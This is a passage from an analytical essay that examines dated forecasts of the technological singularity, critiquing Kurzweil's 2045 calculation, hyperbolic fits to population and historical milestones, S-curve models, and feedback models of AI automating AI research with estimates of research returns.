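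Kurzweil gives numbers for each step of the hardware half of this argument, but not for the software half. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, points out in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) that he shows software developing fast in some sense but never compares its pace with that of hardware. It is therefore unclear why the two should be ready at about the same time.

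He has also described the 2029 milestone in different ways. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do" by then. That is a much stronger claim than passing a text-based conversation test, because it includes physical work such as cooking, nursing and repairing roofs.

### The calculation of 2045

The calculation of the singularity compares a year's output of computers with all the human brains on Earth:

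1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ cps.
2. The world spends about $1 trillion a year on computing by 2030, up from $100 billion in 2005. That is a billion purchases of $1,000.
3. People therefore make 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ cps of new computing power each year.
4. Ten billion people with 10¹⁶ cps each also have 10²⁶ cps.
5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ cps. A year's production is then 10³⁵ cps, a billion times the power of all human brains.

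By the early 2030s, people would be adding as much computing power every year as all human brains have together. Kurzweil thinks this would be more valuable than the same capacity in brains, because machines share skills instantly, remember accurately and always run at full capacity. Even so, he writes that it "will not represent the Singularity", because it does not amount to a profound expansion of human intelligence. He chooses 2045 because he expects a billionfold increase by then, which he thinks would be profound enough.

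Kurzweil does not explain why the expansion becomes profound at a billion rather than at a thousand or a million, which is AI Impacts' main criticism. A billion might serve as an upper bound, by which point something disruptive should already have happened, but it's unclear why the events of the early 2030s would not be disruptive enough.

The group also notes that Kurzweil counts only the computers made in a year when he should count all the computers in use. If production doubles every year, all previous years together produced about as many computers as the current year, so including them would move the date by only a year.

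### How the date moves with the threshold

The choice of a billion makes a much bigger difference. The table shows when yearly production would reach multiples of all human brainpower if spending stays at $1 trillion a year. The first column of dates counts back from 2045, using Kurzweil's rule that a thousandfold increase takes eight years, a millionfold increase fifteen and a billionfold increase twenty-one. The second uses the curve from his 2001 essay. The last two start from 10⁹ cps for $1,000 in 2005 and assume a constant doubling time.

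| Multiple of all human brainpower | $1,000 must buy | Kurzweil's 2005 rule | His 2001 curve | Doubling every year | Doubling every 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁷ cps | 2024 | 2026 | 2032 | 2040 |
| 1,000 | 10²⁰ cps | 2030 | 2034 | 2042 | 2054 |
| 1 million | 10²³ cps | 2037 | 2042 | 2052 | 2067 |
| 1 billion | 10²⁶ cps | 2045 | 2049 | 2061 | 2080 |

If a thousandfold increase counted as profound enough, the rest of Kurzweil's argument would date the singularity to between 2030 and 2034. Requiring a millionfold increase would move it to between 2037 and 2042. His trend is therefore compatible with a singularity around 2035, and he rejects that date only because he sets the threshold higher.

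The table also shows a problem with Kurzweil's figures. The 10¹⁷ cps he gives for the early 2030s is what $1,000 would buy if computing power per dollar doubled every year from 2005. To reach 10²⁶ by 2045, it would then have to double about every five months. He also gives a higher figure for the early 2030s, 10²⁰ cps, which includes special-purpose chips and idle computers on the Internet. Starting from that figure, it would have to double only about every eight months, which is close to his 2001 curve. But then the world would already be producing a thousand times all human brainpower each year in the early 2030s, and he would be saying that even this much larger change is not yet profound.

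Kurzweil has also been inconsistent about the speed of growth. In the 2005 interview he said information technology would become a billion times more powerful in thirty years, but in Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity* he said twenty-five.

Actual growth has been slower than both. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, and that the doubling time is about sixteen months. Doubling every year for the eighteen years to 2023 would have given a factor of about 260,000. If the doubling time stays at sixteen months, a year's production of computing power will reach a billion times all human brainpower in about 2080. That could happen sooner if growth speeds up again or if the world spends far more than $1 trillion a year. Each tenfold increase in spending brings the date forward by about four and a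 half years.

### From 2029 to 2045, and the 2024 revision

In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) expects nanotechnology, the engineering of devices molecule by molecule, to mature around 2025, a few years before human-level AI. Around 2030, robots the size of blood cells would begin to work inside the brain, adding fast artificial connections to its 100 trillion slow ones. People could then download skills and communicate directly from brain to brain. In the 2040s, they could change their physical bodies quickly and at will.

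Meanwhile, AI would redesign itself in faster and faster cycles until people without enhancements could no longer follow technical progress. In the 2005 interview, Kurzweil said that this moment would mark the singularity. But his calculation doesn't determine when that moment would come. It extends a curve fitted to human engineering past the arrival of such AI. Yudkowsky criticised this kind of extrapolation, and if he is right, the singularity would come before 2045.

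Kurzweil keeps both dates in his 2024 book, writing that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity", but he now expects a smaller change in 2045. In 2005 he expected a billionfold increase, and in a later statement reproduced in Recurrent Ventures' *Ray Kurzweil's predictions* he still said that people would multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold". In 2024 he writes of extending the mind "many millions-fold".

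By his own rule, lowering the threshold from a billion to a million should have brought the date forward by eight years, to 2037, while the slower growth of computing should have pushed it back. The two changes partly cancel out, but he doesn't present 2045 as the result of a new calculation, and he seems to have kept the date while the numbers behind it changed.

He repeated both dates in interviews that year. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* reports that he stood by his 2029 date for human-level AI. The NZ Herald describes him tracing a graph of computing power per dollar over 85 years to show why the singularity was only twenty years away.

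### Moravec, Legg and Hutter

Other researchers drew earlier dates from hardware trends, mostly because they were dating an earlier event. Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second, a hundredth of Kurzweil's cautious figure. If computing power doubles every year, that difference moves the date six or seven years earlier. In a 1997 paper that Kurzweil quotes, Moravec wrote that the power available to a single AI program had doubled every year since 1990, reaching 500 million instructions per second by 1998. If that had continued, a program would have had the power of a brain by about 2016. Moravec allowed more time and expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s.

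Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, forecast human-level AI for 2028, and Hutter's extrapolation pointed to the 2030s. These dates are comparable to Kurzweil's 2029 rather than his 2045, because none of the three depends on computing power reaching a billion times that of human brains.

Hardware turned out to be a poor predictor of when machines would think like people. Kurzweil noted in 2005 that IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer, then nearing completion, would exceed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. But it was far less intelligent than a person, because nobody knew what program to run on it.

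### Allen's objection about software

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves centred their 2011 criticism of the 2045 date on this gap between hardware and software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out their argument. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and to get that software, people must understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves argue that understanding the brain in detail by 2045 would require a massive acceleration in science, because researchers have only begun to understand it.

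Allen and Greaves doubted that such an acceleration would come because of what they called the "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they explain that the more closely researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons. Each discovery reveals more that needs explaining, so understanding the brain becomes harder. This is the opposite of the law of accelerating returns, in which each advance makes the next one easier.

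In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen appeared not to have read the 2005 book, since he cited only the 2001 essay and did not address the book's arguments. In the book, Kurzweil argues that engineers can reproduce what a brain region does with far less computing than simulating every neuron would take. He also argues that much of the brain is repetitive. The cerebellum, for instance, repeats a basic wiring pattern billions of times, so its design is much simpler than the number of its connections suggests.

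These are good reasons to think the brain is simpler than it looks, but they don't show how soon anyone will understand it. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that Kurzweil confuses collecting data about the brain with understanding it. He thought the data might be growing exponentially while insight grew only at a steady pace. Faster scanners show that data collection is speeding up, but not that understanding is.

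Allen and Greaves were probably right about brain science, but engineers built today's language models without a detailed theory of the brain. They took the third route on Allen and Greaves's list, building the models from scratch and training them on enormous amounts of text. Kurzweil's 2029 forecast could therefore turn out to be about right even though the route he described in 2005 was wrong.

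The objection is much stronger against 2045. A machine can be intelligent without working like a brain, but connecting human minds to machines so that they merge requires the detailed knowledge of neurons that Allen and Greaves thought would come very slowly. Linden also doubted that Kurzweil's tiny robots would have enough room to move between the brain's cells.

### Modis's objection about exponential growth

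The physicist Theodore Modis objected that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential forever. He argued that a logistic curve, a kind of S-curve, describes real growth better, though the two look alike at first. Kurzweil often speaks of the "knee" of an exponential curve, where growth seems to turn explosive. Modis replied that if the curve is really logistic, a quantity that has reached the knee will grow only about a hundredfold more before it levels off.

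Kurzweil had anticipated the general objection that exponential growth runs into limits. Critics often compare such growth to rabbits in a new habitat, which multiply until they run out of food. He answers that a technology does reach a limit, but engineers then invent a new technology. His five generations of computing hardware are good evidence that this can happen repeatedly, but they do not guarantee that a sixth will arrive on time or improve as fast as the fifth.

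The evidence since 2005 doesn't settle the dispute. The 11,200-fold gain is far more than a hundredfold, so Modis would be wrong if the knee had come in 2005, but Kurzweil now places it in the early 2020s. As Anil Seth's objection implies, an exponential curve has no real knee, so neither side can use it as a reliable starting point. Growth has continued, but more slowly than Kurzweil projected. The shortfall is smaller than Modis predicted but still enough to delay the singularity past 2045.

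### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil's supporters often cite his past success. By his own count, 86% of the 147 predictions he had made since the 1990s were accurate as of 2010. Recurrent Ventures and HowStuffWorks' *The Singularity by 2045, Plus 6 Other Ray Kurzweil Predictions* both report this figure. It is weak evidence because a forecaster who grades his own predictions can count vague ones and near misses as correct. Checking some of his dated forecasts is more informative.

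| Forecast | Date he gave | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A computer beats the best chess players | By 2000 | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Glasses and contact lenses write displays onto the retina, and visiting a website means entering virtual reality | 2009 | People used ordinary screens |
| Supercomputers reach 10¹⁶ cps | About 2010 | Japan's K computer did so in 2011 |
| Medicine overcomes most major diseases and dramatically slows ageing | 2010s | It did neither |
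| Full nanotechnology | About 2025 | Nobody has built it |

The first forecast comes from HowStuffWorks, and the second from Kurzweil, in *Accelerating Intelligence*. The others come from the 2005 interview and the 2006 article. This small selection is not a fair sample of everything he has predicted, but within it, he did well when he forecast the raw power of computers and what they could do with it, and badly when the outcome also depended on other things, such as consumers wanting a product or a treatment working safely in the human body.

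Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI in 2029 depends mostly on progress in computing. The merger of humans and AI that he expects by 2045 also requires safe devices inside people's brains, and he has already been too optimistic about the medicine and nanotechnology needed for them.

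## Growth curves fitted to history that become infinite at a date

A hyperbolic curve fitted to data becomes infinite at a particular date, so researchers who use one don't have to choose a threshold as Kurzweil did. Most of them have used long records of population, economic output or historical turning points, and most of their dates fall between 2026 and about 2080. In 2026 a blogger applied the method to AI and got a specific day in July 2034.

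### How a fit produces a date

The simplest hyperbolic curve is

N(t) = C/(t* − t)

where N is the size of the population in year t, C is a constant, and t* is the date of the mathematical singularity. Two observations are enough to find t*. N × (t* − t) has to equal C both times, so

t* = (N₂t₂ − N₁t₁)/(N₂ − N₁)

*Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) lists the years in which the world's population reached each billion. It reached 2 billion in 1927 and 3 billion in 1960. If population is inversely proportional to the time left before a date t*, when it would become infinite, these two milestones give t* = (3 × 1960 − 2 × 1927)/(3 − 2) = 2026. Other pairs of milestones give other dates.

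| Milestones used | Years | t* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 billion | 1804 and 1927 | 2050 |
| 2 and 3 billion | 1927 and 1960 | 2026 |
| 3 and 4 billion | 1960 and 1974 | 2016 |
| 4 and 5 billion | 1974 and 1987 | 2039 |
| 5 and 6 billion | 1987 and 1999 | 2059 |

If population had followed the curve exactly, every row would show the same date. A small error in the last point can also shift the date by many years. If population had reached six billion in 1998 instead of 1999, the last row would show 2053. The United Nations marked the seventh billion in 2011 and the eighth in 2022, which give dates of 2083 and 2099. Since the 1970s, the date has moved later by more years than have passed.

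Researchers normally use many points and choose the curve that minimizes the squared errors. This reduces the effect of any one mistake, but the recent points still largely decide the date. Moving t* from 2026 to 2059 changes the population the formula gives for the year 1 by less than 2%, but cuts the one it gives for 1999 by more than half. Nobody knows the population of the Roman world precisely enough to detect the first change.

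### The date of 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, made the best-known fit of this kind in *Doomsday* (1960). They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a slightly more general curve, with t* − t raised to a power. The best power was 0.990, so close to 1 that the simple formula does nearly as well, and the typical error was about 7%. The fit put the singularity at 2026.87, or Friday, 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. With an error that large, naming the day was a joke, and so was much else in the paper, including the assurance that readers' great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

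They chose a hyperbola because people can communicate and work together, so a larger population may be better at overcoming nature, and its growth rate may rise. Animals compete for limited food, so their numbers usually grow more slowly as they become more crowded. If the human growth rate is proportional to the population, the result is the simple hyperbola.

The engineers also calculated how accurately earlier rulers could have predicted the date with the same formula and the population figures of their own day. Charlemagne could have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. The engineers put their own error at about ten years.

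The errors shrink largely because less time was left. Charlemagne's and Elizabeth's errors would each have been about a quarter of the time remaining, and Napoleon's about a seventh, the same as the engineers' own. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a model in which improvements arrive at random times. Even a forecaster who knows the model's parameters exactly remains just as uncertain, relative to the time remaining, all the way to the explosion. The paper does not offer the model as a forecast of AI, but the result suggests that a date two years away deserves no more confidence, relative to the time remaining, than one twenty years away.

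### Why population left the curve

The 1960 formula gives a world population of more than 200 billion for the start of 2026, when the actual population was about 8 billion. The forecast had gone wrong decades earlier. According to Johansen and Sornette, population growth peaked around 1970 at 2.1% a year, faster than the 1.7% the formula gives for that year. But between 1987 and 1999 growth averaged about 1.5%, while the formula required nearly 3%.

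The failure took a long time to show in the totals because population had got ahead of the curve. The mathematician Brad Willms pointed out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to doomsday, there were still more people than the formula predicted. Growth had begun to slow more than twenty years earlier, but anyone checking only the size of the population would have thought the forecast was on track.

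In *1960*, Alexander (2019) attributes the slowdown to a break in a feedback loop, in which more people make more inventions and those inventions allow the world to support more people. Johansen and Sornette describe a model of this loop by the economist Michael Kremer. Kremer assumed that output per person stays at subsistence level, so that all extra output goes into feeding more people, and that technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people. Together these assumptions make population grow along a hyperbola. The first assumption stopped holding once people in richer countries began having fewer children, because extra output then raised incomes instead of population.

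The 1960 forecast was that population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. The paper proposed that governments prevent this by bringing the average family down to just above two children. Growth stopped following the earlier pattern within about ten years, so the forecast was never really tested. That doesn't show that self-reinforcing growth is impossible. Kendiukhov treats population as a case in which a hyperbola describes growth accurately for a limited period but not afterwards.

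The episode still counts against using the method to find dates. The curve closely matched nearly two thousand years of data, but nothing in that fit showed that the feedback was about to weaken. A forecaster who relies on t* needs a separate reason to believe that every link in the loop will keep working until then. Such a reason is hard to find for a hyperbola, because most of the growth comes at the end, when the strain on each link is greatest.

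Alexander suggests that AI might restore the feedback loop by turning money into researchers, without waiting for people to be born and educated. If so, the failure of the population curve would be weak evidence about whether a curve for AI would also fail.

### Later dates from population, output and share prices

Johansen and Sornette returned to the problem in 2001 and found a singularity at 2052 ± 10, although they knew that population growth had slowed. They used United Nations population figures from the year 0 to 1998, estimates of world economic output, and share indices going back as far as 1790. Besides the plain curve, they tried one with oscillations that speed up as t* approaches, a pattern they had also found before stock-market crashes.

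| Series | Plain curve | Curve with oscillations |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 2078 | 2056, or 2079 in a second solution |
| Dow Jones index | 2068 | 2053 |
| Standard & Poor's index | 2067 | – |

They tested the population date by refitting the oscillating curve after dropping points from the beginning or end of the record, or adding one. Seven of the eight fits gave a date of roughly 2052. The exception used data that stopped in 1970, before the slowdown.

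The ten-year margin is too narrow because it covers variations in the data but not the choice of curve, and the plain curve puts the date 26 years later. The close agreement between population and the Dow Jones is also less impressive than it looks, because the two researchers rejected most of their fits to the index for having parameters outside limits they had set in advance, based partly on earlier crashes. Their preferred fit had the Dow reaching 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020. It first closed above 36,000 in 2021 and above 40,000 in 2024. That is a fairly good forecast for one made in 2001, but it required growth of only about 5% a year from 2000, which an ordinary exponential curve could have produced.

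Data on world output narrow down the date even less. Johansen and Sornette tried assuming singularities in 2040, 2050 and 2060, and all three fit the data quite well. They also mention the economist Robin Hanson, who described the same history as three successive exponentials, for hunting, farming and industry. His model has no singularity, though it leaves open whether a fourth, faster period is coming. Johansen and Sornette also acknowledge that the population figures for past centuries come from statistical models, so some of the smoothness in the record may come from the estimation.

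They explain the slowdown by arguing that real singularities are always rounded off. A spinning coin, for example, settles faster and faster, but friction stops it before it completes the infinite number of turns in the equations. They estimate that population growth peaked about eighty years before the singularity, only 4% of the period they studied, so humanity may already be in the transition. This is possible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because both faster and slower growth now count in its favour.

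The transition they have in mind also differs from Kurzweil's. They suggest it could be a severe recession, an economy in balance with nature, or the settlement of other planets, and they do not mention intelligent machines. Their date of 2052 therefore does not support his 2045, though the two dates are only seven years apart. Their mathematics is more relevant, because they show that technology and capital can reach a singularity together even if the population stays constant, provided that each contributes strongly enough to new technology. Explosive growth is therefore possible in principle even in a world with few births.

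### The spacing of historical turning points

Andrey Korotayev, a Moscow scholar who applies mathematics to world history, used a different kind of data. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, analysed 27 milestones that Theodore Modis had compiled and Kurzweil had plotted in his 2005 book. They begin with the formation of the Milky Way and include the first flowering plants, the invention of agriculture, the Renaissance and the Internet. Korotayev measured the rate of change at each milestone as one divided by the number of years until the next, and obtained the formula

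rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)

The fitted curve accounts for 99.9% of the variation. A list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov gave almost the same formula, with a date of 2027. Modis and Panov worked independently, shared no sources, and chose different events for long stretches of prehistory. Korotayev points out that Kurzweil called this pattern exponential without noticing that his own milestones lay on a hyperbola.

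The 2 in the formula means that each milestone arrives about halfway between the previous one and the date when the curve becomes infinite. Doubling the gap between two consecutive milestones and adding it to the year of the first gives an estimate of that date. Modis put the industrial revolution in 1775 and the next milestone, modern physics and the car, in 1900, and this 125-year gap gives 2025. The gap from 1900 to 1950 gives 2000, and the one from 1950 to 1995 gives 2040. Milestones from millions of years ago can't narrow this range, because moving the date by a century makes no visible difference to how well they fit. The date therefore depends on a few modern events that Modis selected, although the billions of years of history make the fit look impressive.

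Anyone who lists turning points will probably include more from recent times, because people know and care more about recent events. A curve fitted to such a list will become infinite soon after the author's lifetime, whatever the century. The agreement between Modis and Panov doesn't rule out this bias, since they published their lists within a few years of each other. A better test would be to fit curves to lists that historians made in 1800 or 1900. If those curves also became infinite in the 2020s, the pattern would be much harder to dismiss.

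The result also varies with the method. In *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, Korotayev (2017) gives 2004 for what he calls the Panov–Diakonov singularity. In 2018, he published a date of 2027 for Panov's list.

Korotayev expects the pace of change to begin a long decline after the date his curves give, 2027 or 2029, rather than to explode. He sees no reason to think, as Kurzweil does, that technology will speed up by many orders of magnitude. On his reading, it would count in his favour if nothing spectacular happened by 2030. He reissued the analysis in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2025).

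### A Tuesday in July 2034

Cam Pedersen's fit is the only one here that takes a singularity date from data about AI. Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, collected five indicators:

- scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge for language models
- the amount of text a dollar buys from a model
- the time between major model releases
- the share of code written by AI
- the number of papers about "emergent" behaviour posted on the research site arXiv over twelve months

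Pedersen first looked for a single date that fitted all five indicators. The best date was always the last one in whatever range he searched, because a hyperbola with a very distant singularity is practically a straight line, and straight lines fitted most of the data well. He then examined each indicator separately and kept only those with a date that fitted better than any earlier or later one. Only the count of papers had such a date, 18 July 2034, and Pedersen added a countdown clock.

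When a reader found that three of the test scores were wrong, Pedersen corrected them and reran the calculation. The date stayed the same to the millisecond, because the scores had no influence on it. The code indicator had no influence either, because it consisted of two data points, and a hyperbola can always pass exactly through two points.

Pedersen calls the exercise "unhinged", and nobody should take the date's precision to the millisecond seriously. But only the curve fitted to the papers becomes infinite at a date, and he takes this as serious evidence that machines are improving steadily while people's excitement about them is accelerating. He thinks 2034 marks the point at which people can no longer make coherent collective decisions about AI. He believes this breakdown has already started, and cites companies that lay off workers in anticipation of what AI might do and laws that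 are out of date before they take effect.

The data don't support the first half of this conclusion. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so they could not have followed a hyperbola however fast AI was improving. Pedersen took logarithms of the amount of text per dollar before fitting, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale represents exponential growth. His indicators are therefore compatible with machines that improve faster every year.

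The paper count is also hard to interpret. Researchers may write more about emergence because AI has become more surprising, because there are more AI researchers, or because the word is fashionable. Pedersen accepts that the excitement may level off, in which case the curve would have no singularity. His date is close to several forecasts of superintelligence but doesn't corroborate them, because he was not trying to date superintelligence.

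### S-shaped growth

A curve that levels off and a curve that goes to infinity can come from almost the same equation. In the version that Johansen and Sornette discuss, a population p grows at the rate

dp/dt = r × p × (K − p)

where r is a constant and K is the largest population its surroundings can support. If K is fixed, the result is an S-curve, like that of bacteria in a dish. But people can raise K by inventing things. If K rises more than in proportion to p, growth keeps accelerating and the curve is a hyperbola. Modis, who objected to Kurzweil's exponentials, and the people who fit hyperbolas therefore disagree mainly about whether growth can keep raising its own ceiling fast enough.

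Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, conclude that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future. They expect the present approach to AI to reach its ceiling and the current wave of research to fade around 2035 to 2040, unless someone finds a new theoretical basis for AI. They model the history of AI as the sum of three S-curves, one for each wave of research since the 1950s. Their main data are a running total of famous AI systems from 1950 to 2023, which they check against the number of AI papers on arXiv. In both series, the current wave grows fastest in about 2024. They date its end two standard deviations (a measure of the curve's width) after that point, when the curve has completed about 97% of its rise. This gives 2040 for the systems and 2036 for the papers.

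The choice of data weakens this conclusion. The main series counts notable systems without measuring what they can do, so a chess program counts as much as a model that can carry out research. Good's intelligence explosion needs only one sufficiently capable system. It could happen even while the number of notable systems was levelling off, perhaps because only a few companies could still afford to build them.

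The ceiling is also uncertain, because the data stop in 2023, before the supposed midpoint. Separate fits to systems from universities, companies and collaborations between them have midpoints in 2017, 2022 and 2021 respectively, all earlier than the midpoint for the total. Their ceilings for the current wave add up to about 1,190 systems, but the fit to the total gives 1,665. For papers on language, the fit puts the fastest growth in early 2022, several months before the release of ChatGPT drew far more people into the field.

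Jin and colleagues also found that their model did much better than a single exponential, which they take as evidence against Kurzweil. But a formula with a singularity, of the type Johansen and Sornette used, did almost as well on the total number of systems. On a standard score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, the three S-curves got 168.55 and the singular formula 168.88, a negligible difference. The S-curves had smaller percentage errors and were clearly better for university systems alone. Even so, the series behind their main forecast gives little basis for deciding whether growth will level off or go to infinity.

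They also think a fourth wave will probably begin quietly before the third is exhausted, as happened before. In their fit, the second wave added about four times as many systems as the first, and the third is on course to add about 26 times as many as the second. If a fourth wave were larger than the third by a similar factor, the total could still be accelerating after 2040, even though every wave was S-shaped.

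## Models in which AI speeds up AI research

The 1960 population forecast failed because its curve depended on a feedback loop that had broken. Other forecasters start from a feedback loop, recursive self-improvement, instead of from a curve. If this loop is strong enough, progress will be faster than the steady trends that Kurzweil extends to 2045. This is the main theoretical reason to expect a singularity before 2045. The forecast dates depend on a few numbers that researchers have barely begun to measure.

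### Researchers who run on faster computers

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff modelled how quickly this loop could run. As Kendiukhov describes it, the model covered a research community of people and AI whose growth depended on spending and on the computing power that each dollar bought. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) retells a simpler version with the same arithmetic as Yudkowsky's argument, in which each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the one before. Moravec later found that the total time can be finite even if speed does not double with each generation of machines. It is finite if speed grows with the square of the number of generations, but infinite if speed grows only in proportion to that number.

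Kendiukhov adds the wait before AI can do this research. His illustration, in which AI matches people after ten years and reaches infinity about two years later, works as follows:

1. Processor performance doubles every 18 months, so it grows 1.587-fold a year.
2. The median of published estimates gives the human brain 10¹⁹ operations a second. A leading supercomputer could do about 10¹⁷, so people were 100 times ahead.
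3. While people do the engineering, AI improves exponentially and closes the gap in ln 100 ÷ ln 1.587 = 9.97 years.
4. AI then becomes the engineer. Its growth rate rises in proportion to its own intelligence, and the formula reaches infinity after another 1 ÷ ln 1.587 = 2.16 years.

Each further factor of ten in the human lead adds just under five years, all of them before parity. Counting from 2020 gives these dates:

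| Human lead in 2020 | Parity | Infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2025 | 2027 |
| 100 times | 2030 | 2032 |
| 1,000 times | 2035 | 2037 |
| 10,000 times | 2040 | 2042 |
| 100,000 times | 2045 | 2047 |

A hundredfold error in the human lead would move the singularity from 2037 to 2047. An error that large is quite possible, because published estimates of the brain's computing power run from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵. The highest estimate puts the singularity in about 2062, while the lowest implies that computers overtook the brain before 2020. Kendiukhov offers the numbers only as an illustration, and like older hardware forecasts, they leave out software.

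The two-year wait after parity doesn't depend on the human lead, but it does depend on the assumption that an engineer who is twice as intelligent improves AI twice as fast. If doubling the engineer's intelligence raised the speed by only 7%, the wait would be about 22 years. Kendiukhov shows that if the speed rose only with the logarithm of intelligence, AI would never reach infinity.

### The feedback equation

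Recent models follow software instead of processors, because its delays are shorter. They use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technology in general. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI. This is the paper that Clark, Hinton and Bengio signed, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. In the equation, software of quality A improves at the rate

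g = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

where g is the growth rate of A, L is the amount of research labour and c is a constant. The two exponents have plain meanings:

- λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect less than that, because researchers duplicate one another's work.
- β measures how much harder progress becomes. If β is 1 and the software is already twice as good, the same researchers improve it at half the rate.

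With a fixed number of human researchers, g falls as A rises. Companies have kept progress going partly by hiring more people. Once AI does all the research, better software supplies the extra labour. If a company makes its AI twice as efficient, for example, it can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. L is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

g = c′ × A^(λ − β)

where c′ is another constant. Everything now depends on the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. If r is below 1, problems get harder faster than the workforce grows, and progress slows down. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, each improvement makes the next come sooner. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 in exactly the same cases.)

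For r above 1, the date follows quickly. When A rises by 1%, g rises by (λ − β)%. Since A grows at the rate g, the growth rate g itself grows at the rate (λ − β) × g. It follows that 1/g falls by the same amount, λ − β, every year. Starting from 1/g₀, it reaches zero, and the growth rate becomes infinite, after

1/((λ − β) × g₀) years.

Suppose AI takes over all AI research at the start of 2030 and g₀ is 1.1 a year, so software improves threefold a year. If λ − β is 0.2, the formula diverges after 1/(0.2 × 1.1) = 4.5 years, in the middle of 2034. If λ − β is 0.05, it diverges after 18.2 years, in 2048. The last column of the table uses a faster starting pace, a doubling every four and a half months.

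| λ − β | Date of infinity, g₀ = 1.1 | Date of infinity, g₀ = 1.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 2032.3 | 2031.4 |
| 0.2 | 2034.5 | 2032.7 |
| 0.1 | 2039.1 | 2035.4 |
| 0.05 | 2048.2 | 2040.8 |
| 0 or less | Never | Never |

At the slower pace, a singularity at the start of 2035 requires a λ − β of 0.18, and one at the start of 2045 requires 0.06. If β is 1, r is 1.18 for the 2035 date and 1.06 for the 2045 date. A difference in r too small to detect with existing data can therefore move the forecast by ten years.

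The later dates also require software to improve much further. Doubling the speed of research takes a 32-fold rise in A if λ − β is 0.2, and about a millionfold rise if it is 0.05. A tenfold speedup takes a 100,000-fold rise in the first case and a 10²⁰-fold rise in the second. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical and computational limits, but they don't know how far away those limits are. The limits would be much more likely to stop the slow explosion of 2048 than the fast one of 2034.

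The calculation is heavily simplified. It assumes that AI takes over research on a single day and that people contribute nothing afterwards. The number of chips and the exponents stay constant, and new software is put to use as soon as it exists. A better AI is treated as more researchers of the same ability. Davidson and his colleague Tom Houlden, of the research organisation Forethought, have relaxed the first assumption by modelling a mix of human and AI labour in which AI's share rises over time.

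The starting date also matters, because if full automation comes a year earlier, so does the singularity. The AI Futures Project has a more detailed model of this kind. Its November 2026 update was titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", according to the references in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

### Estimates of r

The best-known estimates of r come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data on three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean an explosion. But the 90% intervals that Chan and colleagues report are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values at which progress would slow. The title of Ho and Whitfill's article, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, suggests that they did not consider the question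 settled.

Chan and colleagues average the central estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Every doubling of software quality then raises the growth rate by 31%, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, nine of them take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and what is now a year's progress takes about five weeks. (They add up whole doublings, which is slightly slower than the continuous formula. By their method infinity comes after 19 months, and by the formula after just under 17.)

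The figure of 1.40 for λ is suspicious because Jones's version of the equation doesn't allow λ to exceed 1. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. A likely explanation is that AI companies were buying far more chips while they were also hiring, so some of the progress attributed to researchers came from the chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this bias and say that r would be lower if computing power were fixed or growing slowly. One of their examples is the transformer, which gives large gains when companies train with a lot of computing power but fairly small ones with little. If r is 1.39 but λ is only 1, λ − β falls from 0.39 to 0.28, and the singularity in the 2030 example comes about a year later. If r is also too high, the singularity could come decades later or not at all.

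Other problems could push the estimate in either direction. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published in a field, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields if the field is defined too narrowly and includes irrelevant people if it is defined too broadly. Existing estimates measure how efficiently companies train AI, but the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently they run it. Most estimates also leave out improvements that companies make after the main training, such as better tools, and including these would raise r. r would also be higher if one brilliant AI researcher could achieve what any number of mediocre ones could not.

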